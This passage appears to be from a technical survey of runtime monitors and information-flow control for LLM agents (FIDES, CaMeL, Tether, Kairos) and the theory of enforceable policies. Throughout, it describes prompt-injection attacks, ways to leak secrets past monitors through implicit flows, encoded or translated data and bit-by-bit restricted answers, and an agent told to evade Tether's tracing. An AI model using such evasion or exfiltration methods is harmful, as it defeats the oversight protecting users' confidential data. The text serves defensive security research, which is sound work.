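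The Agenra policy language comes with a tool that checks whether a revised policy preserves every old workflow. The tool uses a list of pairs, each matching usage counts under the old policy with usage counts under the new one, starting with all counts at zero. For each pair, the new policy must accept every call that the old policy accepts, and the call must lead to a pair that is also on the list. If this always holds, every sequence of calls that worked before still works, however long it is. Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the permission list, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call all pass automatically. For other revisions with finite quotas, software generates a list of pairs and Lean checks it.

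Shivakumar and colleagues tested 51 revisions. The tool certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Each check took about a tenth of a second. The researchers wrote the revisions themselves, and 24 of them are the possible orderings of four permissions, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the tool would work on a company's real changes. The tool can also fail to certify a harmless revision.

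The tool did certify one real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised an agent's free-message quota from five to ten. But Dyad gives back a use when a message fails and resets the quota after a time, and Agenra's model does neither. The proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time and that the tools return the same results under both policies.

A revision that preserves every old workflow can still be unsafe. In another of the paper's examples, an agent may email a summary of a report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two keeps the old workflows working but also allows a second email. When the tool can't certify a revision, a separate search can look for forbidden calls in sequences of events up to a chosen length. For the report task, searching sequences of up to six events took under a second and covered about 67,000 states. Searching up to eight events took over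 two and a half minutes and covered 12.3 million.

Simple checks can also find mistakes. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a short-lived token for each approved call. Some tokens require the agent to hold others first, and some combinations are forbidden. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the system's analyzer had to compare only 28 pairs to find that the agent could never delete a customer, because the prerequisites conflicted with the forbidden combinations.

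### From a written rule to a formal one

All these tools check the formal policy, which may differ from what the company meant. FORGE can use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation has no formal guarantee. The model may leave out a clause, invent a rule or get a condition wrong. This is a serious risk for long rulebooks, such as the airline and retail ones in their customer-service tests, each hundreds of lines long.

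Palumbo and colleagues apply two checks to a translated policy. The coverage check looks for written requirements that no formal rule represents, and the faithfulness check looks for formal rules that the text doesn't justify. A translation can pass both and still be too narrow. For example, Rule 2 forbids external email after the assistant has read a confidential file. A translation that covers only the `read_file` tool passes both checks, because the requirement has a formal rule and the text justifies it. But if a search tool can return the same confidential text, the assistant can still email it to an outsider. Using a solver to generate examples of allowed emails may help, because a manager who can't read Datalog can recognize one that should be forbidden.

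Model-written policies can also be too strict. In Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task. In Suresh and Gao's tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks under Progent's policies and 78.4% under AgentCap's. They say Progent did worse because its policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. The comparison favours AgentCap, since its developers ran the tests, once each, and wrote its policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks.

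People also leave out requirements. Agenra's original policy for the report task required the email to go to Alice and to contain only public information. It didn't require the text to come from the report, so the agent could have sent Alice any public text, including text an outsider had written. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their experiments, the policy allowed five such emails, while a guard they had written by hand blocked all five. They then required the text to come from the tool that removes private fields from the report. But the agent could still run that tool on an outsider's text and send Alice the result, so they had to add a rule about the tool's input.

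## What label tracking guarantees when a language model handles the data

Even a policy that matches its owner's intent can fail if the labels it relies on are wrong. Rule 3 blocks an external email that derives from confidential data if untrusted content influenced it, so the monitor needs two labels for every draft, one for confidentiality and one for trust. Researchers have known for decades how to compute such labels for ordinary programs and what they guarantee. The same theory applies when a language model writes the draft, but the resulting labels are so conservative that the policy blocks much ordinary work.

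### Labels and how they combine

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels in a lattice, which orders them from less to more restrictive. Any two labels in a lattice have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels. The simplest lattice for confidentiality has the labels "public" and "confidential", and the result is confidential if any input is.

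Richer labels are possible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that presents FIDES, use the set of people who may read the data, and the join is the intersection of the sets. Suppose that Dana, her colleague Amir and the company's lawyer may read the merger plan, while Dana, Amir and the vendor may read some correspondence about a delivery. A draft based on both then gets this label:

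{Dana, Amir, lawyer} ⊔ {Dana, Amir, vendor} = {Dana, Amir}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join. The draft may go to Amir, but not to the vendor, who is not allowed to read the plan, or to the lawyer, who is not allowed to read the correspondence.

For trust, the label can be the set of people who may have written the data, and the join is the union. If Dana and Amir can edit the plan, and Dana and the vendor wrote the correspondence, the draft gets this label:

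{Dana, Amir} ⊔ {Dana, vendor} = {Dana, Amir, vendor}

A single outsider in the set makes the draft untrusted. Each step the data passes through can only remove readers from its label or add writers to it, so the label never becomes less restrictive unless someone deliberately makes an exception.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two FIDES policies that check these labels, one for trust and one for confidentiality. Rule 3 is looser than either, because it blocks an email only if the email would fail both. It allows the payroll email, which fails only the confidentiality policy because the outside payroll firm isn't a permitted reader of the salary table. A reply to the vendor based only on the vendor's own message fails only the trust policy, so Rule 3 allows that too.

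### What the labels prove

The strongest guarantee one could ask for is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982. Schoepe (2018), in *Flexible Information-Flow Control*, models a program as a function that takes a public and a secret input and returns a public and a secret output. Let public(*p*, *s*) be the public output for public input *p* and secret input *s*. The program satisfies noninterference if, for every *p* and any two secrets *s* and *s′*:

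public(*p*, *s*) = public(*p*, *s′*)

Someone who sees only the public output then learns nothing about the secret. Because the formula compares two runs, a later section covers its enforcement separately.

A program can violate noninterference in two ways. Suppose that `plan` is the text of the merger plan, and `merger` is true if the company intends to merge:

```
# Program 1
send(vendor, plan)

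# Program 2
if merger:
    send(vendor, "Thursday works for us.")
else:
    send(vendor, "Friday works for us.")
```

Program 1 contains an explicit flow because it copies the secret into the email. Program 2 never copies the secret, but it contains an implicit flow because the secret determines which of the two emails it sends. A vendor who knows the program can tell from the email whether the company intends to merge, which is one bit of information.

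Taint tracking, the practice of copying labels from inputs to outputs, follows only explicit flows. Both emails in Program 2 are fixed sentences that contain no secret data, so a taint tracker labels them public and lets them pass. Schoepe and three co-authors worked out what taint tracking does prove, and named the property explicit secrecy. The definition amounts to the following test:

1. Run the program once and write down the operations it performed, leaving out the tests that led to them.
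2. Apply this fixed list of operations to the same public data with a different secret.
3. The public results must be the same, for every run and every alternative secret.

When Program 2 runs with `merger` true, the list contains one operation, which sends "Thursday works for us." That operation sends the same email if we apply it with `merger` false. Likewise, the operation from a run with `merger` false always sends "Friday works for us." Program 2 therefore satisfies explicit secrecy, even though it leaks the value of `merger`. Program 1 fails the test because its one operation sends a different email for each plan.

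Let *d₁* be the stored data the program ran on, and let *g* be the function that the list of operations computes on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any *d₂* with the same public part as *d₁*, *g*(*d₁*) and *g*(*d₂*) also have the same public part. This is noninterference for the path the program took. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the choice of path.

Explicit secrecy doesn't limit how much can leak in this way. A program could test the plan letter by letter and send a fixed "A" for each A, a fixed "B" for each B, and so on, which would reproduce the whole plan without any explicit flow. Honest programmers rarely write such code. One chapter of Schoepe's thesis examines 56 JavaScript programs with various security problems and finds that taint tracking is enough for most of them. Agents may be a harder case, since an attacker can plant text that asks for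 this kind of encoding.

### One confidential message among forty

A tracker can follow data through ordinary code because the code specifies which values go into each result. In a language model, any word in the context may influence any word of the output, so FORGE links each output to every message the model received. For the same reason, Costa and colleagues label the output with the join of all the labels in the context.

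This has one advantage over taint tracking in ordinary code. If a model reads the merger plan and then writes "Thursday works for us", the sentence gets the plan's label even though it contains none of the plan's text. The monitor then blocks the email, so the trick in Program 2 fails when the choice happens inside the model.

The disadvantage is over-labelling. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to answer forty emails from forty people. Thirty-nine come from customers and are public. The other, the seventeenth, comes from the lawyer and is confidential because it discusses the merger.

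- If the assistant reads all forty emails first, everything it writes afterwards is confidential, and the monitor blocks all 39 replies to customers.
- If it answers each email before opening the next, the first 16 replies go out, and the monitor blocks the 23 replies to customers that come after the lawyer's email.

The monitor blocks these replies, even if none of them mentions the merger, because it can't rule out that the lawyer's email influenced them.

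Labels that list the allowed readers make this worse. If only Dana and the sender may read each email, the first email has the label {Dana, customer 1} and the second has {Dana, customer 2}. Their join is {Dana}, so after two emails the assistant can't write to any customer, even if the lawyer never wrote. The label is correct, since a reply to the second customer could repeat what the first one said, but a useful assistant has to answer more than one customer. Trust labels have the same problem, because one email from a stranger makes everything the assistant does afterwards untrusted.

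One way to narrow the labels is to run the model again with less in its context. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a response and has the model rewrite the response from those messages alone. The new response doesn't need the other messages' labels, because the model didn't read those messages the second time. A small implicit flow can remain, since the discarded messages may have affected which ones the method kept. FIDES and CaMeL instead keep the data away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

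### FIDES hides data from the planner

FIDES uses a model in two roles. The planner chooses tool calls, while an isolated model processes text and has no tools. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose Dana asks for a summary of the vendor's message to be sent to Amir:

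1. The planner calls the tool that reads email. FIDES stores the text as `#email_0`, and the planner sees only that name.
2. The planner asks the isolated model to summarize `#email_0`. FIDES stores the answer as `#summary_0` and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner proposes an email to Amir with `#summary_0` as the body. FIDES inserts the actual text just before the call.

An instruction planted in the message reaches only the isolated model. It can make the summary false or empty, but it can't change the recipient or trigger another tool. The policy can therefore require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted while allowing an untrusted body.

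The same method would help with Dana's forty emails. If the isolated model drafts each reply from one email alone, each draft gets only that email's label. All forty replies can then go out, provided the senders' addresses count as trusted (a mail server can authenticate them).

Costa and colleagues argue that their label-tracking loop can enforce explicit secrecy. They define the property for agents and prove a supporting lemma, but don't state a full soundness theorem. They assume that the initial labels are right, that the stored data each tool reads and writes is known to the system, and that the model always gives the same response to the same input. They also exclude side channels such as the timing of network traffic.

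Even under these assumptions, the planner's choices can leak information. Suppose the planner has inspected the merger plan, and two variables hold public notes, one proposing Thursday and the other Friday. The planner can choose which note to send based on the plan. Both notes keep their public labels, so a policy that checks only the label of the email's body allows the call, and the vendor learns one bit about the plan, as in Program 2. Costa and colleagues decided against noninterference because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible write after a tool call that may read confidential data, which for an email assistant is Rule 2.

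They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Over-labelling causes most of the drop from the first column to the second. FIDES recovers part of this loss in every environment except travel, where the policy already lets many tools run in an untrusted context and the variables only make the tasks harder for the model. On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gain was 16 points, so part of the loss comes from GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables, and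 newer models may do even better than o1.

With the policies on, no attack succeeded against FIDES, after the researchers excluded three that AgentDojo had wrongly counted as successes. Without the policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could then open a variable and obey its contents. The perfect score depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text.

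FIDES can't complete tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy correctly blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if no single sequence of calls and final answer works for all the data the tools might return. They count about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as data dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks.

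Some data-dependent tasks succeed by luck. One asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Transaction amounts and dates were trusted, while subject lines were hidden in variables. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious by its large amount without opening the subject line, so its context was still trusted when it changed the password. This violated no policy, but an agent that needed the subject line to decide could not have completed the task.

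### How much a restricted answer can carry

Often the planner needs only a small fact from untrusted text. For example, when Dana asks her assistant to create a calendar event if one of her emails requests a meeting, the planner has to know whether one does, but not how the sender phrased it. In the FIDES design, the planner can require an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one option from a list. The software that generates the isolated model's output then excludes every other answer, so a planted paragraph can't reach the planner. The AgentDojo runs didn't use this feature, so the results above don't measure how well it works.

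A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. The limit therefore depends on the type of answer and the number of calls:

| Type of answer | Bits per call | Bits in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 100 |
| One of four options | 2 | 200 |
| A day of the year | about 8.5 | about 851 |
| Text of any length | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |

Two hundred bits is enough to hold a short secret in full. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 64 answers with four options each, and a 16-digit card number fits into 27.

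The labels in FIDES record the type of an answer but not how many answers there have been. In any lattice, the join of a label with itself is that same label, so a context with a hundred "yes or no" answers has the same type label as a context with one. A company that wants to limit the number of answers needs a separate counter, like the ones Dogwood offers.

A few bits can also do a lot of harm. The email's sender may be able to steer the isolated model's answer, and a false "yes" to "Did a manager approve this invoice?" could release the payment. Restricted answers are safest when every option leads to something the user would accept. An untrusted email could reasonably determine whether the assistant files it under "sales" or "support", but not whether the assistant pays an invoice.

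### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has a model write the plan as a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. A simplified program for Dana's summary might be:

```
email   = read_email(sender="vendor")
summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarize this.", email)
send_email(to="amir@ourfirm.example", body=summary)
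```

The system then executes the program and checks its calls against information-flow policies. The main guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The model that writes the program sees only trusted text, such as the user's request.
2. The program is therefore the same whatever the vendor's message contains.
3. Planted text can change the values that pass through the program, but it can't add a call that the program doesn't contain.

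Label tracking becomes easy again because each value's source is explicit in the program. `summary` gets the label of `email`, and the recipient keeps the label of Dana's request. A confidential file that the program reads for another purpose doesn't affect either label.

The guarantee covers the program's text, so how much it protects depends on what the program does with untrusted values. If Dana asks the assistant to forward a report to whatever address the vendor's message gives, the program has to take the recipient from the message, and only a policy on that argument can stop the email from going to an attacker. If the program contains an `if` that tests untrusted data, the attacker may be able to choose which branch runs, but only from those the planner wrote. An `if` that tests confidential data can also leak a bit of information, as in Program 2, unless the system labels everything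 inside the branch as confidential.

A plan written in advance can handle only the alternatives that the planner foresaw and wrote branches for. It can't handle "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the right tool calls depend on a list that the planner hasn't read. For this reason, *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) left CaMeL out of a test with 60 open-ended tasks.

Hempel and colleagues, who developed a competing system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases, apparently one out of 629, compared with 47.0% without a defence. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 38.0% of tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. They ran each configuration once, and nobody was available to approve actions that CaMeL had blocked, so the agent might complete more tasks with a real user. They also cite CaMeL's own figures, which show that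 it uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

### Tether tracks labels through the operating system

FIDES and CaMeL both require information about what each tool reads and writes. This is hard to provide for a coding agent with command-line access, since a single command can start a script that reads ten files and uploads one of them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) takes labels from system calls instead. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over the network.

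Tether runs each command on a disposable copy-on-write layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It translates the system calls into 11 abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks each action against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. Here is the paper's main example, with the merger plan in place of an inventory file:

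1. The agent uploads `report.txt` to an outside website. The file is public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. The agent copies `plan.txt` over `report.txt`. Tether allows this and gives `report.txt` the plan's label.
3. The agent repeats the command from step 1. Tether blocks it because `report.txt` is now confidential.

A monitor that checks only the command can't distinguish the first upload from the second. Tether also detects the plan after the agent copies it through several temporary files, because the label moves with each copy.

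Tether avoids some over-labelling because it distinguishes copying a file from reading it. If the agent prints the plan on the screen, the text enters the model's context, and the context gets the plan's label. If the agent only copies the file, the text stays out of the context, so the context remains public and the agent can still send public files elsewhere.

However, Tether can't track how data moves within a running program, so it assumes that anything the program writes may contain everything it has read so far. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes the word "done" to `b.txt`, `b.txt` gets the label of `a.txt`. FIDES takes the same precaution with a language model because it can't track how data moves within the model either.

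Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove several facts about their policy, including that secret data never leaves the machine, however many allowed actions the agent takes. These proofs concern the abstract actions. Nobody has proved that Tether translates every system call correctly, so the researchers tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. That agent's success rate fell from 40% at first to zero after three rounds of testing. One of the gaps in the tracing involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. Anyone who relies on Tether also has to trust the operating system, the sandbox and the software that intercepts network traffic.

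To measure false alarms, the researchers replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. The causes were:

| Cause of the false alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected file, which the task hadn't asked for | 50 |
| The agent contacted a website that the task description didn't list | 7 |
| A command opened secret files, whether or not it used their contents | 17 |

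Only the last group, about 1% of the harmless runs, is over-labelling. A typical case is a command that searches the whole disk for a word and so opens every file, including the secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as having read them all.

These figures are probably optimistic. They cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes background processes and databases. The researchers also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so they didn't test it on entirely new material. Trackers of this kind can't catch attacks in which the flow of data is permitted and the harm lies in the content, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is supposed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28% of the trajectories they examined for this purpose in one benchmark and 22% in the other would require a language model to inspect the content.

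A false-alarm rate of 4.7% can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand is an attack and the monitor blocks every attack. Out of 100,000 runs, it would correctly block 100 and wrongly block about 4,700, so only about one blocked run in fifty would be an attack.

A language model that reviews commands isn't clearly better in this respect. On the same recordings, the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught 91.6% of attacks and interrupted 9.7% of harmless runs. Given Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% of attacks and interrupted 3.5% of harmless runs. It detected no attacks hidden inside scripts in either setup, because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do.

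### Kairos compares values at the boundary

Kairos, Hempel and colleagues' system, treats the whole agent as a black box inside a virtual machine. It monitors which files the agent reads and writes in the shared working folder and what the agent sends and receives over the network, but not how the agent turns inputs into outputs. Kairos could label everything that leaves the machine with the join of the labels on everything that went in, but they expect that this would hold up nearly every action after the first untrusted read.

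Kairos therefore compares values, much as AWS's integrity rule does for account numbers. It treats an address as trusted if the same address, ignoring capitalization and spaces, appeared in the user's request or came from another trusted source. It treats an outgoing message as sensitive if the message contains a word or other string from a sensitive file. This avoids over-labelling in Dana's mailbox, because the lawyer's email makes a reply to a customer sensitive only if the reply repeats something from it. However, a single common word counts as a match, so Kairos will sometimes treat a harmless message as sensitive.

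Kairos relies on the strong assumption that the agent doesn't disguise values. If a planted instruction tells the agent to translate or encode the merger plan before sending it, Kairos may find no match. It will still treat an unrecognized address as suspicious. But the policy wouldn't stop the agent from sending the disguised plan to a trusted address, such as the vendor's billing address in Dana's own request. Kairos therefore doesn't guarantee explicit secrecy, because translating a secret and sending it is an explicit flow.

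Kairos guarantees that every change to the shared folder and every network request passes through the monitor, and that any change or request the monitor refuses never takes effect outside the virtual machine. The exception is the agent's traffic with its model provider, which Kairos always allows. The guarantee holds even for a fully hostile agent, as long as the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly and the model provider doesn't collude with the attacker.

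When Kairos can't confirm from the policy that an action is safe, it can often put the action on hold and let the agent continue provisionally. A language model then decides whether to release the action. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about as many as without a defence. Refusing all such actions instead hardly changed attack success, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks.

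In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of the agent's actions by itself and held the rest, of which the language model released all but one. Without the language model's review, Kairos would have refused about one harmless action in six. A refusal early in a task can prevent all the later steps, which may explain why this rate of refusals halves the number of completed tasks.

Strict enforcement substantially reduces the number of harmless tasks that all three systems tested on AgentDojo can complete. With no model or person allowed to override the policy, FIDES completed about half of these tasks, Kairos 43% and CaMeL 38%. The FIDES tests used a different model, so these figures are not a reliable ranking, but the losses are similar even though the three systems assign labels in very different ways.

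The Kairos results also come from an easier setting than the one Kairos was built for. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Kairos received the name and arguments of each tool call through an adapter. A monitor at the edge of a virtual machine can observe only files and network requests, and would probably have to hold more actions.

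## What a monitor that sees one run can enforce

Even if every label and log entry is correct, a monitor has to decide on each call during the run without knowing what the agent will do next. The rules it can enforce depend on its powers, especially whether it can only stop actions or can also delay them. Most monitors for agents can only stop actions, because nobody can recall a sent email.

### Schneider's theorem

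Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only under three conditions:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
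2. The monitor can't see the future, and the program may end at any moment. It therefore can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. A monitor that rejects a run does so after finitely many steps, so every violation has to show at some finite point.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows at some finite point and nothing later can repair it. Rule 4 isn't one because it requires a comparison between runs, which the next section covers. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" isn't one either, because however long the assistant goes without confirming a payment, it might still do so later.

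One of Schneider's examples is almost Rule 2. It forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and the monitor needs only two states:

| State | Reading a file | Sending a message | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | allow, and move to "file read" | allow | allow |
| File read | allow | stop the program | allow |

For Rule 2, the monitor would change state only for confidential files and would stop only external email.

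Policy engines for agents usually refuse a call and let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors end the program. He argues that letting a monitor do either doesn't change which rules it can enforce. He also points out that a monitor for a stricter rule enforces every looser rule that follows from it. A monitor for Rule 2 can therefore also enforce Rule 3, as long as confidential data enters a session only through file reads.

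### Safety properties that a monitor still can't enforce

A monitor that sees one run can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) adds a condition, which it credits to Viswanathan, that a program must be able to determine whether any finite beginning of a run violates the rule. A rule that the assistant never starts a script that would run forever fails this condition. It is a safety property, because each violation happens at the moment the script starts, but no algorithm can tell for every script whether it will ever finish. A company could instead enforce a stricter rule that a program can check, such as allowing only scripts that finish within 1,000 steps in a test run on the same input.

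Some rules meet this condition, but no monitor can enforce them. One reason is that a monitor's own response can break the rule. A monitor that can only end the session can't enforce "the assistant never ends a session without writing an audit entry", because ending the session early would itself break the rule.

A monitor can also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program signals that it has finished, so the service lends the resource to a second program. The first program then uses the resource again. The monitor can now detect that the signal was false, but both programs already have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to determine, at the time of the signal, whether the first program would use the resource again.

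### Edit automata hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can postpone an action until it knows whether the action is acceptable. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), model such monitors as edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress an action, which means accepting it from the program without performing it, and it can insert an action, which means performing one itself. Here is how it would enforce the confirmation rule:

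| The program requests | The monitor performs | The monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| pay | nothing | pay |
| update the ledger | nothing | pay, update the ledger |
| confirm | pay, update the ledger, confirm | nothing |

The monitor releases the payment only if the confirmation arrives. It also holds back the harmless ledger update because it has to keep the actions in their original order. While it holds them, it falsely reports to the program that both actions succeeded. Databases use the same idea for transactions, whose changes take effect together or not at all.

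Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for what they call renewal properties. An endless run complies with a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings comply, so the monitor repeatedly reaches points where it can safely release the actions it is holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the confirmation rule if one confirmation covers all earlier payments.

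If each payment needs its own confirmation, the rule is no longer a renewal property. In a run that goes pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, and so on, every payment eventually gets its confirmation, but at least one is always outstanding. A monitor that waits until none are outstanding would therefore wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about a program that opens and closes resources. A company could release each payment together with its own confirmation, but this changes the order of the actions, which the strictest version of their definition doesn't allow.

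If every run eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any rule on single runs that a program can check and that allows the agent to do nothing. In the extreme case, it could hold every action until the end of the session, examine the list, and then perform only an acceptable part of it. This is useless for an agent that has to read a file before it can decide what to do next, because the monitor can't supply the file's contents while it is holding back the read.

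Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit and use email as their example. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait to see how the program handles the reply before deciding whether to send the email for real, because no reply will come until the email has gone out. Delay can cause a similar problem. If the monitor holds a share purchase for an hour, the purchase may go through at a different price.

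### A gate for actions that nobody can recall

Ray proves a version of Schneider's theorem for monitors that can't delay actions. His gate receives each proposed action before it takes effect and must immediately allow or block it. The gate bases its decision on that action, the earlier actions that took effect, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts from outside, such as whether a file is confidential.

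In the theorem, a bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run that no continuation can make compliant, and every other finite beginning is a good prefix. A gate is sound if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix and, if they go on forever, the infinite run complies with the rule. A gate is transparent if it lets every action of a compliant run through unchanged as soon as the agent proposes it. A gate that blocks everything is sound for Rule 3, and a gate that allows everything is transparent, but neither is very useful. A gate for Rule 2 that blocks the payroll email is sound for Rule 3 but not transparent.

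Ray's theorem covers any rule that at least one run can satisfy. A gate can be both sound and transparent for such a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognize the rule's good prefixes. In the basic version, the memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, including one for each key (such as a recipient). In a more general version, the gate can use any computable procedure.

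One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which tracks the actions that have taken effect and blocks a proposed action exactly when adding it would produce a bad prefix. Every violation of a safety property contains a bad prefix, and the gate never lets one take effect, so it is sound. Every prefix of a compliant run is good, so the gate never blocks an action in such a run.

For the other direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that isn't a safety property:

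1. Some endless run *x* then violates the rule, although none of its beginnings is bad.
2. Let the agent propose the actions of *x* one after another. Up to any step *n*, these proposals match the beginning of some compliant run.
3. The gate can't tell which of the two runs it is watching. Transparency requires it to allow step *n* of the compliant run, so it allows step *n* of *x* too.
4. This is true for every *n*, so all of *x* takes effect, and the gate isn't sound after all.

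The gate's memory must also be able to recognize good prefixes, because the gate allows every action in a finite list exactly when the list is a good prefix.

The definition of soundness above is stronger than the one Ray prints, which requires only that no bad prefix takes effect. Ray's version is too weak for the second half of the proof. No prefix of *x* is bad, so a gate that allows everything would count as sound for the confirmation rule. In his appendix, Ray infers that *x* has a bad prefix, which contradicts how he chose *x*. The argument works if an endless run must also comply as a whole, as Ligatti and colleagues require, so the error seems to be in the definition rather than the theorem.

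The confirmation rule shows what a gate loses by not being able to wait. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment:

- If the gate blocks it, the gate isn't transparent, because the assistant might have confirmed the payment next, and that run would have complied.
- If the gate allows it, the assistant may go on to read its inbox over and over without ever confirming. The gate can't recall the payment. It can't block the inbox reads either, because a confirmation could still follow any of them.

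When one confirmation covers all earlier payments, an edit automaton can enforce this rule only because it can delay the payment. Ray shows that letting the gate replace actions or decide at random doesn't help.

This limit matters little for Cedar, Dogwood and FORGE, because their policies can't express the confirmation rule anyway. They allow or deny the current call based on that call and facts about the past. A run violates such a policy at the moment a forbidden call takes effect, so all of these policies are safety properties.

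### Rules 1, 2 and 3 under the theorem

Rules 1, 2 and 3 are all safety properties if the gate receives the right facts:

| Rule | What the gate has to remember | What it assumes about the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1: approved recipients only | nothing | the list is correct, and the call shows every address the email will reach |
| 2: no external email after a confidential read | whether a confidential read has happened | it learns of every confidential read before it decides on the next email |
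| 3: no external email that combines confidential data with untrusted influence | the labels of everything that could contribute to an email | the original labels are correct, and no link between events is missing or superfluous |

All three also assume complete mediation, which Schneider's file-reading example needs too, because a program may have well-hidden ways to send a message.

Under Rule 2, the gate may be able to identify a file as confidential only when the file tool returns it. The gate can still enforce the rule at that point, because Rule 2 forbids the later email, not the read. A rule that the assistant must never receive confidential text would be harder to enforce, since the gate would have to allow or block the read before the file's contents were available. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theorem for such cases by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from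 events that it can only observe. Whether a monitor can prevent the assistant from receiving a file depends on the system. FIDES can hide a tool's result from the planner, whereas a gate that checks only outgoing calls can't.

Rule 3 is a safety property only if "influenced" refers to recorded links. A monitor such as FORGE can check those links before the email goes out. For a single agent that keeps everything in its context, the monitor only has to remember two flags. With many agents and files, it needs the whole event graph. The general version of the theorem allows this because evaluating plain Datalog always terminates.

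In a stricter sense, the vendor's message influenced the email only if the model would have written something different without it, which a monitor can't determine from one run. FORGE's cautious links are a substitute for that test. Schneider describes the same kind of substitution, in which monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the flow is absent.

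### Deadlines

A deadline can turn the confirmation rule into a safety property, because a missed deadline is a violation that nothing can repair. Suppose that one of the next three actions after a payment has to be a confirmation:

| The assistant proposes | Decision |
|---|---|
| pay | allow |
| read the inbox | allow |
| email a colleague | allow |
| read the inbox | block, because this would be the third action without a confirmation |
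| confirm | allow |

The gate is sound and transparent for this rule, but it can't make the assistant confirm. If the model never proposes the confirmation, the gate blocks everything else and the payment stays unconfirmed. Ray counts this as compliant because a confirmation could still come. In a similar example from Schneider, the only action a seller may take after receiving a payment is to deliver the service, but the seller may also stop without delivering it.

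A ten-minute deadline is also a safety property, but the gate can't enforce it. When the tenth minute passes without a confirmation, the assistant may not have proposed anything that the gate could block. Schneider points out about a similar rule that a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. To enforce the deadline, the gate would need credentials to send the confirmation itself, or to cancel the payment at a bank that accepts cancellations.

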